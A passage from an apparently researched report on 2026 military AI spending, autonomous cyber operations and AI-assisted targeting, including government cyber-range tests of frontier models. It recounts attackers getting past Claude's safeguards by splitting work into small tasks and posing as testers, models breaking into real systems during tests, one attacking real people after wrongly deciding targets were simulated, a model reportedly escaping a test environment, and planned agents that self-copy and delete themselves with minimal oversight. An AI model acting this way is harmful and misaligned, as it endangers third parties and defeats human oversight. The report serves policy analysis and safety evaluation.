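The same official said the group could take up to five years to spend the money, or finish in two. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, which is less than the Pentagon sought for autonomy in 2026. But the official expected heavier spending in the early years, and the services would presumably have asked for more money later.

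### What Congress had approved by December 2026

The $350 billion in reconciliation money depended on a bill that stalled in Congress. By August, the House had passed a budget plan with only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate had postponed a vote on its own $60 billion version. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

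In the ordinary budget, the House Appropriations Committee gave the group the $1 billion the Pentagon had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes an "additional" $3 billion, spread across the armed services. If that comes on top of the requested $1 billion, the total would be $4 billion, or about 7 percent of the April request.

Neither bill had become law by early December. Congress had passed only a stopgap that holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. Hadley (2026) explains in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that the stopgap doesn't extend money from the 2025 reconciliation act, and that such measures typically prevent the Pentagon from starting new programmes. Cohen (2026) reports in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators still had no deal days before the deadline.

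| Step | Date | Money for the group | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | Before October 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Fiscal 2027 request | April 2026 | $54.6 billion | Not approved |
| House appropriators' bill | June 2026 | $1 billion | Not law |
| Stopgap act | September 2026 | No more than the 2026 rate | In force until 11 December |
| Senate appropriators' draft | November 2026 | An additional $3 billion | Not law |

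At the 2026 rate, the group would receive about $45 million for the 72 days the stopgap covers. The larger of the two proposals would multiply its annual budget many times over, so Congress hasn't rejected the idea. Senate appropriators argue that drones need steady annual funding, which "one-time infusions of cash" can't provide.

### AI software, hacking and testing

The reconciliation request put about $103 billion under "next-generation technology and autonomy", which covers low-cost autonomous systems, AI and counter-drone weapons. If all of the group's $53.6 billion belongs there, about $49 billion is left for AI and everything else. That could include a very large government investment in AI computing, but the public documents don't show how much the Pentagon intended to spend on it. This money, like the drone money, depended on a bill that Congress hasn't passed.

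The reconciliation act of July 2025 is more informative, because it is law and lists some AI projects. It provided $250 million to expand Cyber Command's AI work and $145 million to develop AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems. It also provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific, without specifying how much was for AI. These sums are small beside the drone request, but they fund work closer to the capabilities in the forecast. A few hundred million dollars could pay for a lot of work on hacking agents if the developers started from a commercial model.

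The same act gave $124 million to improve the AI capabilities of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. That is 31 cents for testing for every dollar of development, counting the $395 million for Cyber Command and attack drones as development. The ratio may overstate spending on AI testing, because the center could also spend the money on using AI to run ordinary weapons tests.

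Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for the whole department, because the Pentagon combines research, development and testing in the same accounts. The Senate's 2027 draft has $203 billion in those accounts and $285.6 billion for procurement, or 71 cents for every dollar of procurement. Counting the group's $53.6 billion, which is also labelled research, would raise the figure to 90 cents without funding any more testing. The $300 million a year that the Pentagon expected to save by shrinking its operational test office is less than 1 percent of what it later requested for the group.

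The group tests drones, and Bloomberg Government describes it as working with American commandos to evaluate various systems. But it is also helping choose what the military buys, so its tests are not outside evaluation.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also changing who controls these weapons. In April, Hegseth promised a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which MeriTalk describes as a joint headquarters within a larger command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a defence policy bill that provides for a separate command under a four-star officer. The bill follows what a staff member described to Breaking Defense (2026) as years of debate about how to centralise drone operations. The committee's summary says the bill permits the new command, so the Pentagon wouldn't have to create it.

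Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct operations, while the army, navy and other services normally recruit, train and equip the forces. The new command would have "service-like authorities", which suggests that it could do some of both, as Special Operations Command already does. Each service would set up its own component of the command.

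The command doesn't exist yet. It needs legislation, and Hegseth's target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test an approach in which operators and companies adapt equipment together in short cycles, and units near the front have more control over money and decisions. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*, reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

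That arrangement could make weapons better suited to their users, who would discover faults quickly. It would also leave fewer people between the buyer and the user to object to a weapon on safety grounds. The Senate's version of the command would have special authority over testing and evaluation, according to DefenseScoop. If Congress gives Hegseth's command the same authority, one organisation could help choose a weapon, test it and use it in combat.

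### Britain and China

Few other countries publish figures that separate military AI from other equipment. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, Britain promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current parliament, and about £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The spending on autonomous systems averages more than £800 million a year over a five-year parliament. The web is more relevant because much of it is software for finding and attacking targets.

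Britain had no law on frontier models when it made these plans, so domestic law gave developers no reason to prefer military customers.

China publishes an official defence total but no figure for AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used public purchasing records to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is old and misses secret purchases, but it shows substantial military demand before China's rules on generative AI took effect in 2023.

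### Private spending and where models are built

Technology companies spend far more on AI infrastructure than any of these programmes receives. In early 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together, that is roughly $500 billion, much of it for data centres and chips.

Amazon's figure alone roughly matches the $203 billion the Senate's draft provides for all Pentagon research, development and testing, including aircraft and missiles. The full $54.6 billion for the drone group would equal about 11 percent of the three companies' combined spending, and the group would have had up to five years to spend it.

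The comparison is imperfect because data centres also host ordinary websites and business software, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. But a similar gap exists between the military and the model developers. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with the company was worth at most $200 million, less than 1 percent of that.

Because companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does, they will almost certainly build the most capable general-purpose models for civilian customers first. The Pentagon couldn't match them even if it spent its entire AI budget request, unless it took over their staff and data centres. These companies also earn too little from military customers to abandon the civilian market to avoid testing rules.

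The spending gap is much weaker evidence about who has the best hacking tools. An agency can get early access to a commercial model, as the National Security Agency did with Mythos, and add its own secret knowledge of software flaws.

### Civilian rules, Ukraine and China

The Pentagon launched Replicator a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force and two years before California passed SB 53. The very large 2027 request came after the EU's duties for frontier models and California's act had both taken effect. The drone effort therefore began without migration, though the timing doesn't rule out migration in 2026.

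The reasons officials gave all concern war. Whitney cited drone combat in Ukraine, and Hegseth introduced the new command by discussing lessons from Ukraine. Senate appropriators named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Cheap drones in the war with Iran have given the Pentagon a more immediate reason to spend. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions.

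Officials might leave out an embarrassing motive, so the pattern of spending is better evidence than their speeches. The Pentagon also requested money for weapons that no AI law affects, including $47 billion for munitions and $17.1 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield in the reconciliation request alone. Drone funding grew much faster than the overall budget, which rose by 42 percent. But civilian rules on frontier models don't restrict drones either, so those rules can't easily explain the faster growth.

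Budgets show changes in what governments want more clearly than changes in what companies offer them. If a new law led a developer to sell a hacking feature only to an intelligence agency, for $200 million, the sale would be less than half a percent of the drone group's request, and the public would never see it in a classified budget.

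## Autonomous cyber operations

Civilian testers have measured AI hacking more closely than AI targeting or persuasion. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells commercially. The model had broken through a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The US Army has a programme to build hacking agents for offensive missions, but by October it had got only as far as choosing a bid.

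### What an agent does in a cyber operation

A hacking agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next one. An attack begins with a search for weaknesses, such as a programming mistake or an exposed password. The agent uses a weakness to get into one machine, then moves to others and gains permissions until it reaches its target, where it may, for example, copy data, alter it or shut something down.

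A long attack needs reliability as well as skill. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the agent can't retry a step that fails. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete about 19 percent of its attacks. At 99 percent, it will complete about 72 percent. Real agents can retry, which improves their odds, but a small gain in reliability at each step can still make success routine rather than occasional.

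States want such agents because skilled people are scarce. Just Security cites research showing that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as Russia used up the resources it had prepared. Agents could run many intrusions at once without a trained operator for each.

Defenders need most of the same abilities as attackers. A bank's security team has to find the flaws in the bank's network, and often has to prove that an intruder could use them, before it knows what to repair first. Up to that point, the team's AI agent does the same work as a thief's, and the main difference is that the bank has authorized it. Removing a model's ability to hack would therefore also make it worse at defence.

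Attackers can still use autonomous cyber capabilities more freely than defenders can, according to Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose view is reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the machines that keep its wards running.

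### What civilian tests have measured

AISI tests models in two ways. Narrow tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

The narrow tasks have four levels of difficulty. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview.

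The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and simulates a small, weakly defended company network where the designers planted a way in. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

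GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve Zero Energy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The 12 successes in 12 attempts don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a one in 20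 chance of the same result. AISI nevertheless regards its findings as a minimum, because a range can't measure ability beyond what solving it requires.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't predict what a member of the public could do with the models. The results are a better guide to what a government could do with a version that refuses less.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit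 them without a person guiding each step.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes testing the same model for OpenAI on 226 challenges that use real systems. The model solved more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol but failed 140 of them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian government body, joined AISI in July to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model must build a complete working attack from a known flaw. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models overall.

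| Test | Result | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks | GPT-5.5: 71.4% | Mythos Preview: 68.6%; GPT-5.4: 52.4% | Digital Watch |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 attempts | AI Security Institute; Digital Watch |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 attempts | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Constantin |
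| Irregular's challenges on real systems | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | Irregular |
| Joint British and American test of Kimi K3 | Top American models: 76.2% on average | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Shen |

AISI also estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3's scores suggest that a lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability.

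### The Army's offensive programme

Army Cyber Command runs the US Army's offensive and defensive cyber operations, and so far its soldiers have done most of the hacking. It now wants AI agents to take over some attacks under a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a document telling contractors that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would find targets and "neutralize" them, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently.

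The programme is at an early stage. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces its progress through public records. The command presented the idea to companies on 24 June 2026 and received 65 proposals. Five companies presented in early October, and the command and its partner organisation picked one on 8 October, with a contract to follow. Slides from June listed a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. If the work still takes six months, the prototype is unlikely to arrive before April 2027.

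Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises The Intercept's reporting on the planned agents. The organisers require the agents to "operate with minimal human oversight", even on networks with no outside connection. In an example from the slides, an agent arrives on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes a version of itself for each. The Army could set some triggers in advance for what the agents attack and where, but it also wants them to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". The agents would report back as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards. A person would therefore approve the mission but probably not each step, and might learn of a mistake only after the agents had deleted themselves.

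The command appears to have published nothing about how it will test the agents or who must approve an attack. It didn't answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that an agent might reach its target but disable an American water utility on the way, because the enemy had been operating from the utility's computers.

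The Pentagon's autonomy directive would require senior approval for a drone with this much freedom, but it excludes cyber capabilities. President Biden's 2024 framework required extra checks on self-spreading malware until President Trump's NSPM-11 revoked it on 5 June. Army Cyber Command showed companies its slides about self-copying software 19 days later, though it had presumably planned the event before the revocation. The classified annex to NSPM-11 may contain a similar rule. If it doesn't, ECHOTRIBBLE faces fewer known checks than it would have faced in May.

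The most capable hacking model probably won't run in ECHOTRIBBLE. Frontier models run on large servers in data centres, which an agent on a disconnected laptop can't reach. ECHOTRIBBLE would presumably need a much smaller model adapted for the job. That model would be less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, but findings about GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't apply to it.

### Defensive agents and their safeguards

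The same command has been much more open about its defensive agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, initially with nearly a dozen people. The task force has designed a complete team of agents to protect the Army's networks, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). It trains the agents, runs them in an isolated environment and then lets them work on the Army's own network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them before the next task.

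Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that none of the agents had yet strayed and that the command would gradually loosen their limits. The command uses these agents itself, and no outside evaluator has publicly confirmed his account. Eubank also said that the limits draw on human experience of both attacking and defending networks, so experience from the defensive task force could help the command build offensive agents.

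Through Project Griffin, a separate pilot, the Army is looking for agents that detect intruders and respond to them. The agents would work with a human operator at first, but officials haven't ruled out full autonomy later. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the Army's published requirements. The system must record every action it takes and let administrators set how confident it has to be before it acts. It also needs a switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo what it has done. More than 100 companies applied, and by October the Army had narrowed the field to two.

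Some of the contrast with ECHOTRIBBLE comes from the nature of the work. The Army can install an off switch on its own network, but it may have no way to send a stop command to an agent hiding in an enemy's network. The incentives also differ, because the Army suffers if a defensive agent shuts down the wrong server, whereas an offensive agent's mistake may harm a foreign hospital whose managers never learn what happened.

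Public information about other military programmes is sparse. US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across the armed services, received the $250 million for AI in the 2025 reconciliation act, but the act doesn't specify how much is for attack. According to Red Hot Cyber, the start-up Twenty sells software that automates offensive operations against many targets at once. Its investors include In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm founded with the CIA's support, so at least part of the American intelligence community is interested.

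In Britain, the published work is defensive. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes government trials of frontier models for protecting public networks, on the grounds that simulations give only a limited idea of how models perform in practice. In China, military and commercial work may not be clearly separate. A joint report on Chinese models published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes an annex about the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

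### Attacks with civilian models

The best-documented case of a state using AI agents for hacking involved a commercial American product. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in only a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

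Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes an operation in which attackers set the goals and rough limits, and Claude searched for weaknesses, broke in, moved through networks and collected data. The attackers avoided Claude's safeguards by dividing the operation into thousands of small, plausible tasks and posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. This worked partly because attack and defence look so similar in their early stages.

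The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates, and the company released few technical details that would let others check them. It also said Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to verify its findings. The models that solved Zero Energy a year later are much stronger.

This report counts the operation as dangerous use in the civilian market because the attackers used a public product whose developer has civilian obligations. Classifying by user would make it a state intelligence operation. The group didn't need a military version, and Anthropic discovered the operation because it could monitor its customers, which it can't do for Claude Gov on classified networks.

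In another suspected Chinese operation in July 2026, eight AI agents spent four days breaking into a Taiwanese government network, stealing data and taking over accounts with little human supervision. The Israeli security company Dream documented the attack, according to Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026).

Criminals and other attackers also seem to be using AI more. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The tools used mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. They gave a typical attacker no new capability, and the weaknesses exploited were not new. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models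 or illegally resold access to closed ones.

Three weeks earlier, experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that software companies were finding, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI in more of their attacks without carrying out many more attacks.

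### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security tests, though nobody had asked them to. They mostly used basic methods such as trying exposed passwords, according to Martin. The organisations affected included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases involving Claude, in which the instructions described a simulation but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

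AISI had its own incident in July, during a test that gave agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

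The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A US security firm said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

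These incidents happened in civilian settings, under some of the most experienced testers in the world, and became public because developers and AISI published them. An army whose agent strayed into a neutral country's power grid would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the absence of known military incidents is weak evidence that none has occurred.

The incidents are also relevant to ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents are supposed to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones with little supervision. Leading models failed to do that in tests. An agent that wrongly decides its surroundings are simulated is dangerous anywhere, but more so if its owner has told it to destroy things and to report back as little as possible.

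### When the tester also attacks

The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the voluntary tests of commercial models' hacking abilities that President Trump ordered in June. It isn't an outside evaluator, because it also spies on foreign networks and has reportedly deployed Mythos. By long-standing arrangement, its director also commands US Cyber Command. The same person therefore decides which commercial models are powerful enough for special treatment and leads the organisations most likely to want to use them for attacks.

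There is a good case for letting an intelligence agency run the tests. AISI's ranges lack active human defenders, and people who have faced such defenders could design harder and more realistic tests. An intelligence agency can also test models against secret flaws and the systems that foreign adversaries use, which a civilian laboratory can't do. Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group sees value in finding problems before release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Few other agencies have the necessary experts, and Rajeev Gupta of the cyber insurer Cowbell doubts that any agency has enough to keep up with AI.

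The conflict of interest is clearest when a test turns up something useful. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used internet router, a tester concerned only with safety would tell the manufacturer, who could repair it. An agency that also spies might keep the flaw secret and use it, as agencies have sometimes done with flaws they found by other means.

The agency's judgment of the model itself could also be biased. The agency might exaggerate the danger to discourage a public release and keep foreign rivals from getting the model. Or it might play down the danger so that the developer keeps improving a tool the agency uses. Since the benchmark and the results can stay secret, outsiders couldn't detect either bias.

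Britain separates the roles more clearly. AISI is part of the civilian science department. The NCSC, which helped with Zero Energy and with AISI's security after the July incident, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also has an offensive role. This lets people with operational knowledge improve the test while a civilian body publishes the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published success rates, costs and its own configuration error on 1 December. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) then urged organisations to reassess their risks. GCHQ may still benefit from what it learns, but outsiders can read and criticise the tests.

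The United States already has a civilian counterpart, CAISI. If CAISI ran its own tests alongside the NSA's and published its scores, officials with access to both sets of results could at least see any large disagreement between them.

### Where the capability is now

The best hacking models in the public evidence come from commercial developers, so that evidence doesn't support the claim that peak capability is found in the least regulated deployments. The claim could still be true if an intelligence agency has secretly combined a commercial model with its own collection of undisclosed software flaws, and no public test could rule that out.

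The public also can't use the full ability that AISI measured. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work and extra vetting for customers who want broader access, according to Thesis9. This resembles the form of migration in which a developer withholds an ability from the public but supplies it to selected users. However, the restrictions come mainly from OpenAI's own safety policy, even if California law gives that policy some legal force. Approved private defenders can also get access, so the ability doesn't go only to exempt users.

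In one case, a government order directly removed hacking ability from the civilian market. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in mid-2026, describe an American export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled both models for every customer. Such an order could leave agencies with models that nobody else may use. The directive was a national security measure, though, not one of the civilian testing and reporting laws named as the cause in the forecast.

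Most publicly known dangerous use takes place outside exempt deployments. The NCSC describes attackers working with open-weight models and resold access, and the Chinese group used an ordinary commercial product. ECHOTRIBBLE presumably still accounts for none of the dangerous use, since it had no contract in early October. Secret operations by the United States, China and others could change these proportions, but outsiders cannot count them.

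The untested-use claim is the most plausible of the three for hacking, although exempt users aren't the only ones who account for untested use. AISI and CAISI have tested Kimi K3's capabilities, and their findings mostly still apply after an attacker removes its safeguards, unless the attacker has also trained the model further or connected it to new tools. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would probably run on an adapted model whose abilities no outsider had examined. If the Army deploys them on a large scale, untested use by exempt users will grow.

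Civilian AI rules would not be an obvious cause of that growth, because the Army has reasons for it that don't depend on laws in California or the EU. It wants agents to take over some of its soldiers' hacking, and officials cite adversaries who already use AI against American networks.

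## Agentic targeting

In the first 38 days of the war that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, helped by AI software that finds targets, ranks them and suggests weapons. Civilian testers have measured how well frontier models can hack, but they don't measure how well a model picks targets for attack. Of the three capabilities in the forecast, targeting seems to fit it best, because nearly all of it takes place in exempt deployments that no outside evaluator is known to have tested. Targeting is also the capability that civilian rules did the least to move into exempt deployments.

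### How a force attacks a target

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. The table shows this sequence for a hypothetical attack on a mobile missile launcher.

| Step | What happens | What software can do | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A drone films a long vehicle under some trees | Image recognition marks it as a possible launcher | An analyst accepts or rejects the label |
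| Fusion of sources | Analysts compare the film with radar, intercepted signals and older reports | A data platform puts everything on one map, and a language model summarises documents | An analyst judges what the vehicle is |
| Nomination | Staff propose the launcher as a target | The platform suggests targets and an order of priority | An officer puts it on the list |
| Choice of weapon | Planners match it with an aircraft or missile | The platform recommends a unit, a munition and a route | A planner picks an option |
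| Legal check | A lawyer asks whether the target is military and who lives nearby | A language model could gather the facts | The lawyer advises the commander |
| Approval | A commander authorises the attack | The platform presents the options | The commander decides |
| Strike | The weapon flies to the target | Guidance software can steer the last stretch | A pilot or operator, unless the weapon is autonomous |
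| Assessment | Analysts study images of the damage | Software reads damage reports and proposes new targets | An officer decides whether to strike again |

Project Maven began with image recognition. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Language models were added in late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude became part of the system. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude is used to quickly scan and summarise relevant documents.

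An agent would carry out several of these steps in a row and choose for itself what to look up next. Maven already does something close to this. Klare writes that after an attack it can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The Department of War's January strategy plans to go further with a project called Agent Network, which is supposed to reach "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The public accounts of Iran describe software that proposes targets, but none describes an agent ordering a strike.

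In March, AI mostly helped the military find unknown or moving targets. It matters less for fixed sites such as barracks, where planners start from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. According to Albergotti, reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

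### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A system that recommends targets to a person is decision support, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. The provisional definition in *Rolling text* (2025), from the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, requires that the system can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention.

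Maven does not meet that definition, because an officer has to order the strike. But the definition is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. An autonomous weapon that is only allowed to attack warships in waters free of civilians could be safer than a decision-support tool whose users approve a hundred recommendations an hour in a city.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* therefore proposes a test that does not depend on a system's label. A system would need extra oversight if it relies on machine learning that has known risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, and that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even as advice. Maven and Lavender would each meet both conditions.

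Annett and Giordano (2025) write in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. They would give software more freedom to gather and classify data, but would require immediate human approval to designate a target or attack it. They concede that this takes time, but argue that only people can judge whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

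### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It can identify the friendly unit best placed to attack a target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

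Use of Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in 2024 was to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 it ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, which gives the system a more secure place in the budget. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps has been widening access since October.

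The official figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. According to an article reposted by techyes, an unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had taken the United States from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise this to 5,000. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The 5,000 figure seems to be what the software would allow, since nothing in the official count comes near it.

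Neither number measures how many targets the software chose. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 strikes. But "supported" could mean that an algorithm identified the target, or only that planners used Maven to assign an aircraft to a building that had been on a target list for years.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Klare puts the death toll above 170. The United States hasn't officially acknowledged responsibility, although its investigators considered American forces the likely cause, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

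The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed the change, but nobody entered it in the main targeting database, as Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

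In March, unnamed sources attributed the error to people, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented it, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. However, Chennamkulath later summarised a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, which reportedly found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

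These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and a faster process that relied on software gave them fewer chances to catch it. Outsiders can't tell how much the speed contributed without seeing the investigation.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes a possible check that would automatically compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. An outside evaluator could test this check fairly easily by planting known schools and clinics in a practice list and counting how many the software flags.

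### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's systems are the best-known example of AI that recommends targets in large numbers, but most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officers. Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 in November 2023 and April 2024 that the Gospel recommends buildings and Lavender recommends people.

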